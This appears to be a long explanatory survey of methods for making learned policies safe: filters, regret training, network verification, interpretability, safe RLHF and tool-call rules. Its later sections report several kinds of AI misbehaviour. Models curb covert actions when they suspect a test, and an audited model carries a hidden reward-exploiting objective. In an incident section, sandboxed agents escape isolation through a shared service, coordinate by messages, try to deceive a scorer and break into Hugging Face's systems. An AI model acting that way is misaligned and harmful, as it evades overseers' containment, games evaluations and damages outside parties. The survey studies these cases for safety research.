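A filter that keeps learning can adapt to such changes or expand into new states. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, treat unfamiliar states as dangerous. They train several neural networks to predict what the system will do next, and they count a prediction as uncertain where the networks' outputs differ. The filter trains entirely inside this learned model, with a reward that penalizes both failures and uncertain regions. A task policy then collects new data while the filter screens its actions. The researchers retrain the model on this data, and the filter can then allow more.

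They tested the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated two-legged walker. The cart had to leave its balanced position for a goal at the edge of what its physical limits allow, far from any of its initial data. It failed at most once in each of ten training runs. On both tasks, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures than the methods they compared it with. One of these, which had no safety mechanism, consistently earned more reward. The walker's progress also stalled, which suggests that expanding the familiar region is difficult when a state has 17 dimensions.

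The method has no formal guarantee. Its safety depends on the model being accurate wherever the networks agree, and networks with similar training can make the same wrong prediction. The filter also needs training on the actions a task policy proposes. Training it with every possible policy is infeasible, so Eisele and colleagues use states reached by the current policy with added noise and by purely random actions. A policy with a different goal might reach states where the filter has had little training. They reduce this problem by retraining the filter in each round.

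Learned models can also include variables that nobody knows how to put into equations. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of sweets. The filter has to recognize motions that will inevitably cause a spill, because once a spill is visible it is too late to prevent it. They trained a network to compress camera images into a list of numbers and to predict how those numbers change with each action. A classifier labels some of these compressed states as failures, and an approximate reachability analysis on the compressed states determines when a safety policy takes over.

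This filter reduced failures by 63.6% compared with a base policy trained by imitation. On a real arm, it corrected a human operator's motions that would have caused a spill, and it still worked with bag colors and backgrounds that were not in its training data. Nakamura and colleagues caution that even a perfect solution would provide an assurance only with respect to the data used to train the model and the classifier. In one experiment, they limited imagined runs to 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from that data. The classifier also learns what a failure looks like from labeled examples, so it could pick up a proxy for danger, like the cleaning robot that avoids yellow signs.

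### Errors of a few millimeters

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measured how much sensing error a filter can tolerate. The experiments used simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a short sequence of movements. An episode counted as unsafe if, for example, the robot moved a bystander object by more than 5 millimeters, pressed too hard or tilted something it was carrying.

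Before each movement, the filter copies the simulator's state and tests the policy's proposal in the copy. If it predicts a violation, it tests 15 other proposals from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest violations. If none is safe, it also considers two simple fallback motions that lift the arm.

With an exact copy, the filter made every policy safer. On the LIBERO-10 tasks, it raised one policy's share of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94.0% but lowered its success rate from 88.0% to 83.0%. Bolla then shifted the objects in the copy by small random distances. A median error of 3.18 millimeters removed 70% of the safety gain on the LIBERO-Spatial tasks. It removed 34% on LIBERO-10, though the confidence intervals with and without the error overlapped.

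In separate tests on LIBERO-Spatial, a position error of 2.35 millimeters hardly affected the filter's ability to flag unsafe proposals, but it made the filter much worse at selecting safe ones. When the policy's first proposal was unsafe but others were safe, the filter picked a safe one only 61% of the time, compared with 100% with exact positions and 28% for random choice.

Large errors can also switch the filter off without warning. If the copy shows an object more than 5 millimeters out of place, the filter counts that constraint as already violated and can't flag a new violation of it. With a network that estimated positions from images, this failure affected 25% of decisions. Checking only the network's median error would have given false reassurance. The median for bystander objects was 0.56 millimeters, but one error in ten was larger than 3.4 millimeters, and the network did considerably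 worse on the objects the robot was handling.

In one comparison, errors in the dynamics did more harm than an error in position. On LIBERO-10, a 10% error in friction reduced the share of safe choices to between 64% and 69%, while a position error of 9.42 millimeters reduced it to 82%.

Bolla also trained networks to replace the exact simulator by predicting which proposals were dangerous. They identified dangerous situations fairly well, but a network that was not given the proposed action did just as well. All of the networks were close to chance at ranking the proposals within a single situation. More varied training data might improve this, since only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions offered both safe and unsafe proposals.

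The experiments were all in simulation, and the filter is too slow for a real robot on the hardware used. When the first proposal was unsafe, the filter needed 5 to 8 seconds, while the robot acts every quarter of a second. The results also show how a policy's dispositions can limit a filter that only chooses among the policy's proposals. On LIBERO-Spatial, in 43% of the cases where the first proposal was unsafe, none of 64 proposals from the policy was safe.

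### Fallback controllers

A separate fallback controller removes this dependence on the policy. In Bolla's experiments, a simpler filter that used only the two lifting motions came within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's safety rate on LIBERO-Spatial and within 3.5 points on LIBERO-10. This filter still needed an exact simulator to decide when to lift.

A safety proof can rely on a fallback controller if designers know which states it works from. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, assume such a controller and a model that includes everything the environment might do. The states the fallback works from are then the certified set, and an agent that starts in one of them never violates the constraint.

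Ordinary fallbacks can leave an agent oscillating at the edge of the safe region or stuck far from its goal. Jin and colleagues have the agent replan instead. When the shield can't verify the policy's next few steps, the agent copies its value estimates for nearby states and updates the copies by simulating what would happen with the shield active. It then chooses the best action according to the updated estimates, and the shield checks that action too. In small grid worlds, looking only a few steps ahead was sometimes enough to find the best route, and the method handled changes to the environment without further training.

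Replanning makes the agent better at its task after the environment changes, but the safety guarantee still requires a safety model that describes the changed environment. If someone moves an obstacle, the shield's model has to include the new position. Because the agent replans from rewards and values it learned in training, a robot that had learned to value the red door would still head for that door, by a better safe route.

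Outside the states where the fallback is guaranteed to work, it may still help, but designers can't promise that it will. For example, braking is usually a good idea on an icy road, but a proof about dry roads can't show that the car will stop.

### Asking for help

A robot that detects a departure from its model could also stop and call a person. For this to give a guarantee, the robot must notice the problem in time, be able to wait safely, and get a correct answer. The corridor robot can wait in cell 5 for as long as necessary, at least while the hatch is closed.

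A drone leaves a person less time to intervene. In both the simulated and the real experiments of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the filter planned 0.4 seconds ahead, which is too short for a person to understand a situation and respond. The drone would first need a fallback, such as hovering or landing, that works under the same conditions that had just invalidated the model.

The person who answers also needs information that the robot may not have. If a sensor reports cell 3 when the robot is in cell 2, a remote operator who sees only that reading will approve the move left. A second camera would help more than having a person review the same reading.

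It also matters which part of the system decides when to stop and ask. A task policy trained only to deliver parcels loses time whenever it stops to ask, so ordinary training would discourage it from asking. If a separate monitor decides and stops the robot, the decision doesn't depend on what the policy has learned to pursue.

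## Can the goal itself be tested or proved?

A separate monitor can stop a robot whatever its goal, but doesn't improve the goal. Engineers who want the goal itself to be right can change the training so that pursuing proxy goals is no longer rewarded. They can also try to prove properties of the trained network, or look inside it for signs of its goal.

### Training on the worst case

A proxy goal can survive ordinary training because the levels that would expose it may be too rare to affect the average reward much. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore study an objective that ignores how rare a level is. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible result there:

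$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected discounted reward under the intended goal. An adversary, which in practice is another part of the training program, picks the distribution of levels $\Lambda$ on which the current policy has the highest average regret. Training looks for the policy that does best against this adversary:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G(\pi; \Lambda).$$

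In the earlier corridor example, the parcel lay at cell 2 in 1% of training episodes, and the door-seeking robot averaged 0.99 out of 1. Its regret is 0 when the parcel is at cell 7 and 1 when the parcel is at cell 2. The adversary would put the parcel at cell 2 every time, and the robot's average would fall to 0.

Theorem 2 of the paper concerns any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable. Such a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible intended reward in deployment, whatever mix of levels deployment brings. The proof is short:

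1. The policy can observe which level it is in, so one policy can act optimally in all of them. That policy has no regret anywhere, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution the adversary could pick.
3. The deployment distribution is one of those.

The argument doesn't use the proxy goal, so the designers don't need to know what it is. The paper also proves a converse, that any policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every possible distribution must be an approximate solution to this minimax problem. If the adversary is imperfect and misses the highest regret by up to $\eta$, the bound rises only to $\varepsilon + \eta$.

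The theorem is weaker when the agent can't observe the level. Suppose the robot can't see the parcel, which is at cell 2 or cell 7, and has time to check only one end. Going left or right at random gives an average regret of 0.5 in both cases, and no policy has a lower worst case. If the parcel is always at cell 7 in deployment, this robot earns 0.5 on average, while a robot that always went right would earn 1. The paper adds a term to the bound for this difference, which is 0.5 here.

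Minimax regret also bears on the theorem about perfect filters. Oh and colleagues' optimality result requires a task policy that is near-optimal from every certified state. If the adversary can start an episode in any certified state, with the filter on, then a worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$ is the condition they need. (Neither paper makes this connection.)

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that picks the levels where the agent earns least, and it filled its collection with unsolvable levels. In one environment, walls cut off the goal in about 80% of the collected levels for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents failed to become competent at anything. An adversary that maximizes regret does not favor unsolvable levels, because the best possible result on them is zero, the same as the agent's, so they have no regret.

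### Mazes with cheese, dishes and keys

The experiments used three families of randomly generated mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. In each family, some levels reward the intended goal and the proxy alike, and others distinguish them.

- *Cheese in the corner.* The agent earns reward for reaching the cheese, which normally lies in the top left corner.
- *Cheese on a dish.* The cheese normally lies on a dish. In distinguishing levels the two are apart, and touching either one ends the episode.
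- *Keys and chests.* The agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Normal levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on 256 distinguishing levels. They compared two regret-based methods with a baseline, domain randomization, which draws levels from the mix. Prioritized level replay stores levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains the agent on them. ACCEL does the same but also adds edited copies, for example with a wall moved. In the main experiments, its edits could not turn a normal level into a distinguishing one.

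Estimating regret requires a value for the best possible result in a level. One estimator used the highest reward the agent had earned there. The other, called the oracle, solved each maze exactly, which is rarely possible outside toy problems.

Domain randomization produced agents with the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mix in the corner and keys families, and about 1% in the dish family. With the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle generalized correctly in all three families at every share above zero, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. The failing agents' proxy reward rose as their intended reward fell, so they were not merely incompetent.

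On the dish levels, domain randomization did worse after 1.5 billion training steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. A regret-based run took about 80 minutes on one processor, compared with 40 for the baseline, because estimating regret requires playing extra levels.

Goal misgeneralization nevertheless persisted in several cases:

- Each regret-based method except ACCEL with the oracle had a share below which it failed. A method that only replays levels can't replay one it has never drawn.
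- With keys and chests, ACCEL with the ordinary estimator did worse than domain randomization. An agent seldom earns a high reward by luck when there are only three chests, so the estimator underrated what was possible and the adversary overlooked the levels that mattered.
- In a set of 122 mazes that differed only in where the cheese was, some agents that did well on average still had blind spots, positions from which they did not fetch it.

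Even when the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, a version of ACCEL that could put the cheese anywhere when editing levels created some and prevented the failure, so the adversary's freedom to build new levels made a large difference.

How easily the network can detect the proxy also matters. The researchers had encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's once. When they encoded each position once, even domain randomization was fairly robust at low shares.

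### What the adversary cannot reach

Theorem 2 covers every mix of levels that the designers can generate, but no mix that includes other levels. If the corridor simulator can't move the parcel away from cell 7, the door-seeking robot has no regret in any level, so the adversary has no high-regret levels to choose. Agents may do better than the theorem guarantees. In one experiment, the distinguishing levels had the cheese only within a region near the corner, but some regret-based agents still learned to fetch it from anywhere. Domain randomization failed to produce such agents for every size of region.

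The reward must also be correct in the rare levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, and designers are least likely to have checked it there. The adversary could make such an error worse. Suppose a fault in the simulator credits the robot with a parcel at cell 2 only if it stops at cell 3. A robot that goes to the parcel then earns 0 when it could have earned 1, so the adversary would keep choosing that level until the robot learned to stop in the wrong place. Ordinary training would rarely include the level, so the error might hardly affect it.

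Finally, the theorem applies to a policy that has reached the minimax solution, but training does not prove that a policy has reached it. To confirm that the worst-case regret is below $\varepsilon$, one must find the worst level or prove that none is worse.

### Proving properties of a network

Once training ends, a policy network is a fixed mathematical function $f$, and a verifier can prove statements about it of the form

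$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

where $X$ is a region of inputs and $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier computes with ranges instead of single numbers.

An engineer wants to prove that a network's output never exceeds 0.8. The network has one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs $\max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 0.5)$. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so bounding them separately shows only that the output is at most 1, and the proof fails. The true maximum is 0.5, but the separate bounds don't account for both terms depending on the same $x$. The verifier then splits the input range at 0.5 and 0.75 and repeats the calculation on each piece. The upper bounds are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, which proves the property. Larger networks need tighter bounds and many more splits.

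An annual competition measures the progress of such tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered, with 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools on 30 sets. α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

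That 94% success rate depends on which problems people submit. The proposer of one problem set ran the same tool on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to certify. After 1,000 seconds on each property, 2,994 properties were still undecided. For one classifier, 14% were undecided.

A network's size is a poor guide to how much a proof about it covers. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but the properties to be proved about it concern small changes to the pixels of particular photographs. The networks are much smaller when the properties cover a whole state space. One set of problems, cersyve, contains control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The verifier must show that a learned safety certificate excludes every failure state and that the system never leaves the certified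 set, which is what an invariant-set filter relies on. The best-known control problems in the competition concern ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. The organizers eventually want tools to output proofs that another program can check. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. This modestly supports Dalrymple's hope that AI systems will help with verification.

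### From single decisions to whole episodes

Most of these properties concern one pass through a network. A verifier could prove that the corridor robot proposes "left" whenever the parcel is on its left, but whether the robot reaches the parcel depends on a series of actions and their effects.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for such questions. The tool needs a finite model of the environment. From a starting state, it queries the network for an action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this until it finds no new states. This produces a model of the environment under this one policy, and a model checker then computes the probability of any event the engineers specify. The number of reachable states limits the method much more than the size of the network does, because the tool must query the network once for each state.

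For the door-seeking robot, the engineers could specify "the robot eventually enters the parcel's cell". This property holds in the 21 of 36 states where the parcel is in the robot's cell or to its right, and it fails in the other 15. The engineers would learn that something is wrong and in which states.

### Writing the intended goal as a property

Neither kind of tool accepts "pursues the parcel" as input. Someone has to replace it with a statement about actions or outcomes, and each replacement leaves something out.

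Proving that a robot eventually reaches the parcel from every state does not prove that reaching the parcel is its goal, because a robot that sweeps up and down the corridor forever, regardless of where the parcel is, also does so. Requiring the shortest route excludes the sweeping robot, and in the corridor it leaves only behavior that is perfect for the intended goal. For most tasks, though, nobody can write down the best behavior in every state.

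A more modest option is to prove that the agent ignores a suspected proxy. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two inputs that differ only in where the red door is. The property is

$$f(x) = f(x') \quad \text{for all such pairs.}$$

If this property holds, the door's position does not affect what the robot does. Such a property applies the same network twice, which the competition's old specification language could not express directly. The version released in 2026 can, and Ladner and colleagues report that most tools handled most problems in the new format.

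Each such proof rules out only one proxy. A robot that walks to cell 7 out of habit also passes the test, because it ignores the door too. The engineers would have to think of that possibility and prove separately that the robot responds to the parcel.

This is harder when the agent uses a camera, because no formula specifies which images show that the door has moved. Some of the competition's problems avoid this difficulty by using an image generator. In one, a generator network takes a distance and four other numbers and produces a picture of a vehicle on the road. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the true distance. The combined network has five inputs instead of thousands. The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and real roads may look different.

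### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also search a network for the goal it represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work, which is called mechanistic interpretability.

A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts some quantity from a network's internal activity. Researchers published many such findings between 2016 and 2019, but Barez and colleagues caution that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network. For example, the door-seeking robot might track the parcel perfectly to steer around it. A probe would then find the parcel's position without error, but it would be wrong to conclude that the parcel was the robot's goal.

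Altering the representation gives better evidence than a probe alone, which can't show that the representation affects behavior. Mini and colleagues' edits to the maze network and Bush and colleagues' edits to the Sokoban agent both showed such an effect. But knowing how the maze network represents the cheese isn't enough to predict when the network will go to the corner instead.

An engineer could apply the same technique to the corridor robot by overwriting the parcel's represented position with "cell 2". This creates a distinguishing situation inside the network without anyone moving the parcel. If the robot turns left, the representation guides it. If it keeps walking right, it may be pursuing the door, or it may never have learned to represent a parcel anywhere but cell 7, because it never saw one elsewhere in training.

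Measures of goal-directedness, such as the one by MacDermott and colleagues, score how well a candidate goal predicts behavior. Someone must supply the candidates, and the score depends on where the agent is observed. In the training corridor, "reach the parcel" and "reach the red door" assign the same value to every outcome, so they get the same score until the researcher moves the parcel.

### Audits with a known answer

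The error rate of these methods is hard to measure because nobody knows the true goal of an ordinary trained network. Researchers can get around this by deliberately giving a network a goal and asking others to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit the errors of reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included searches of the training data, attempts to provoke odd behavior, and interpretability tools. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it.

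This is encouraging for auditors with full access, but it is weak evidence about error rates. Even if the teams had been equally equipped, three successes in four attempts would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. All four investigations were also of a model with a hidden objective, so they can't show how often auditors would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

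Tests of neural network verifiers are further along in this respect. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of 100 synthetic problems with known answers, half with a counterexample and half without, so the set can reveal both missed violations and false alarms. Another set includes counterexamples placed where standard searches are unlikely to find them. Audits of goals would need a similar collection of many models with planted objectives and many without.

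Planted objectives may also differ from those that arise by accident. The model in this audit had learned about reward-model errors partly from documents written for that purpose, and a search of the training data could find them. No record from CoinRun describes the goal "move right", so an auditor would have to notice that the coin was always in the same place.

### What each method establishes

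| Method | What it establishes | Over which situations | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret training | Near-best intended reward, if training reaches the minimax solution | Every level the designers can generate | Correct reward; an adversary that finds the worst levels |
| Verification of single decisions | A stated property of the network's outputs | Every input in a stated region | A formal property; a correct verifier |
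| Model checking of a policy | The probability of a stated outcome | Every state the policy can reach in a finite model | A correct model, small enough to enumerate |
| Changes to internal activity | A representation influences behavior | The situations tested | Knowing what the representation stands for |
| Goal-directedness measures | How well a candidate goal predicts behavior | The situations observed | A list that includes the right candidate |
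| Audits | Whether skilled people found an objective | Whatever they examined | Access to the model and its training data |

Verification and model checking can certify behavior, but only for properties that someone has written down. The last three methods only indicate a goal, but they can suggest which properties to write. If changes to the robot's internal activity show that it steers by the door, engineers can use a verifier to check whether the door ever affects its actions, and add movable doors to the level generator. The adversary may then find failures that nobody suspected, if the generator can produce them.

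All of this is feasible for the corridor robot, because with 36 states a program can check every one. For a robot that sees a real building through a camera, nobody can list the states or define "parcel" in terms of pixels. Engineers would have to rely mostly on varied training and on tests in which the suspected proxy and the intended goal would lead to different actions.

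## Does the same gap appear in language-model agents?

A language model that answers questions or operates software also has a policy. The state is the text it has received and produced so far, and an action is its next response or use of a tool, such as sending an email. Nobody can list these states, and no formula defines a harmful answer. Developers can use the mathematics of cost budgets, but another neural network has to estimate the cost. Since a proof about that network's scores doesn't establish anything about actual harm, in practice developers can measure the model's tendency to cause harm but cannot guarantee its behavior.

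### A budget for harmful answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and a network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The language model then trains to earn high scores from it. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness. One network learns a reward $r(x, y)$ for giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, and another learns a cost $c(x, y)$. Training then solves

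$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le 0,$$

where the $D_{\text{KL}}$ term penalizes the model for moving far from its earlier version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is a constrained decision process in which every episode has one step, and the algorithm adjusts a penalty weight $\lambda$ in the usual way.

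Like any budget on expected cost, this one limits only an average. Harmless responses can have negative costs here, so enough of them can offset a few very harmful ones.

The learned cost can also be wrong. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) tested Safe RLHF's cost model on a novelist's question about picking a lock. The cost model gave an unsafe rating to a response that advised calling a locksmith or waiting. It also rated a refusal unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained words like "dangerous" and "unethical". A language model trained on such scores might learn to avoid alarming words instead of harmful advice, much as the cleaning robot learned to avoid yellow signs. But the robot's training signal was correct. Because the cost model's scores are wrong, this would be a misspecified cost by the definitions used for goal misgeneralization.

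### Certificates for a learned cost

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts, trains a candidate model on the rest, and has the candidate answer the reserved prompts. It returns the candidate only if

$$\bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\, \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le 0,$$

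where $\bar c$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the cost over $m$ responses, and $t$ is a factor that depends on the required confidence. With 4,000 responses, a standard deviation of 5 and $\delta = 0.1$, the average has to be below about −0.1. If the candidate fails, the method returns no model.

Under the theorem, the probability of returning a model with a positive expected cost is at most $\delta$. The theorem assumes that the average cost is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that prompts in deployment resemble those in the test. The researchers acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, the method never returned an unsafe model. Thirty is close to the smallest number of independent trials without a failure that could support a failure rate below 10%, and these trials were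 not fully independent because they reused the same data.

HC-RLHF's comparisons also don't establish that a cost of zero separates harmless responses from harmful ones. Comparisons reveal only differences in cost, so if a cost function $c$ fits them, $c + 5$ fits them equally well. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out. The method still seems useful. When GPT-4 judged responses to 100 prompts, it found HC-RLHF's answer more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and less harmless in 29.

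A later method addresses the weakness of averages. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the earlier model. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of responses does not exceed. Ideally, $Q_{\text{new}}(q) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ for every $q$, so that the new model's worst responses cost no more than the earlier model's worst, and its typical responses no more than the earlier model's typical ones. The constraint used in training is looser:

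$$\int_0^1 \max\{Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q),\, 0\}\, dq \ge \kappa.$$

The integral adds up the improvements and ignores any deterioration. Suppose every response of the earlier model has a cost score of 4, while the new model's responses score 0 in 99% of cases and 50 in the other 1%. The integral is 3.96, so the new model passes with any $\kappa$ up to that value, although its worst responses are much worse. The paper notes that a positive value does not certify the ideal condition. Designers can give more weight to the most harmful responses, which makes such a case easier to detect. In the experiments, the method produced more harmless responses than Safe RLHF, including on a set of prompts unlike those used in training.

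Pandit and colleagues make the strongest claim, calling their method certifiable. They train the cost model on individual responses labeled safe or unsafe, which gives its scores a fixed meaning, and then maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \max\{\mathbb{E}[c] - d,\, 0\}$$

with a fixed $\lambda$. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, their theorem limits the expected cost of an optimal policy to $d + \varepsilon$. (For rewards that can be negative, a safe choice is twice that weight, because the gain from a violation can be as large as $2R_{\max}$.) With a maximum reward of 10 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\lambda$ would have to be at least 1,000. In practice the researchers use a moderate weight that they do not derive from the bound, and training does not necessarily find an optimal policy. Their cost model agrees with human safety judgments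 about 92% of the time. Human raters preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons, so the method may well be an improvement, but the certificate covers an idealized version of it.

Other developers leave the language model's weights unchanged. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model produces its answer. As with a safety filter, the behavior users see may improve while the model keeps whatever goals it had.

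### Formal rules on tool calls

A tool call is easier to regulate than a conversation because it specifies a function and its inputs, such as a recipient and an attachment. A program placed between the model and its tools can check every call against a rule. For example, a rule might forbid the agent from emailing anyone outside the company after it opens a confidential file.

Let $h_t$ be the record of earlier calls and $a_t$ the call that the model proposes. If the program executes $a_t$ only when the rule $\varphi(h_t, a_t)$ holds, every executed call satisfies the rule. The same argument applies to a robot behind a shield, and it holds for any language model with any goal. It assumes that the model can act only through the checking program, that it can't alter that program, and that the information in the record is correct. For example, if the rule forbids sending confidential files,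 the agent can still send a confidential file to anyone if someone forgot to mark it as confidential.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a language for writing such rules. Each rule specifies the event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to do if they are met, such as blocking the action or asking the user. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system built to protect agents from instructions hidden in emails and web pages. One language model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any outside text. Another model reads the outside text but cannot call tools. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every call. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't add a step to the program. On a benchmark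 of office-style tasks, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without these protections.

CaMeL does not guarantee that the agent's answers are true. If an email causes the model that reads it to write a false summary, the user may receive that summary through a permitted call. The rules check a function's name and inputs, so they cannot test whether the summary is accurate or whether the user would approve of the call. They can also miss harm that builds up over many permitted calls, unless someone has written a rule about the whole sequence.

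General-purpose tools cause a different problem, because one permitted call to "run this program" can have almost any effect, and no checker can predict what every possible program will do. Engineers therefore limit what the program can access, usually by running it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The guarantee then depends on the program being unable to escape the sandbox.

### Trained compliance

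Training can make a model follow rules that no checker could enforce, but a good test result may depend on the model recognizing the test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, then trained two OpenAI models to reason about written principles against such behavior before acting.

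After training, the rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

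Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognizes a test and does so 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 96% of tests, its measured rate will be 0.4%, but its rate in ordinary use could be close to 10%. Nobody has shown that o3 behaves this way, but the measured rate alone can't rule it out. Similarly, the corridor robot's good behavior can't show whether it avoids the stairwell or only the filter's corrections.

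Barez and colleagues warn that safety-oriented RLHF is not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing a different goal. Audits for hidden objectives test for such goals more directly, but no one yet knows their error rates.

### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this isolation failed. Agents found weaknesses in a shared service they were allowed to use to install software, and they used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into the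 systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

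OpenAI had tested the sandbox but had no proof that it was secure, so its isolation was an assumption, like the level floor in the corridor. When the isolation failed, what the agents did depended on what they were trying to achieve. Having many agents also made a rare failure likely. If each of 10,000 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of finding a gap, the chance that at least one would find it was above 99.99%. Once agents could communicate, the one that found the gap could tell the others about it.

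Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to obtain the flags without using the specified flaws, but they kept looking for ways to deceive the scoring program because they had read that it would check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

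### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

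These figures are uncertain. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and they found the two main motives hard to separate in many cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did the classifying. The investigators caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. Their evidence also consisted largely of the agents' written reasoning, which may not include everything that influenced an action.

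The goal of getting a passing score explains much of the agents' behavior but not all of it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help other agents. Of the 100 agents in the classified sample, 21 gave helping their peers or the group as a reason for joining the attack. A few agents refused to take part because they judged the activity unethical or outside their task, although over 90% of those active on the message board during the main attack joined in. Copies of the same model therefore behaved differently depending on their circumstances, and a single goal would describe them only roughly.

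### Weak containment or a wrong goal?

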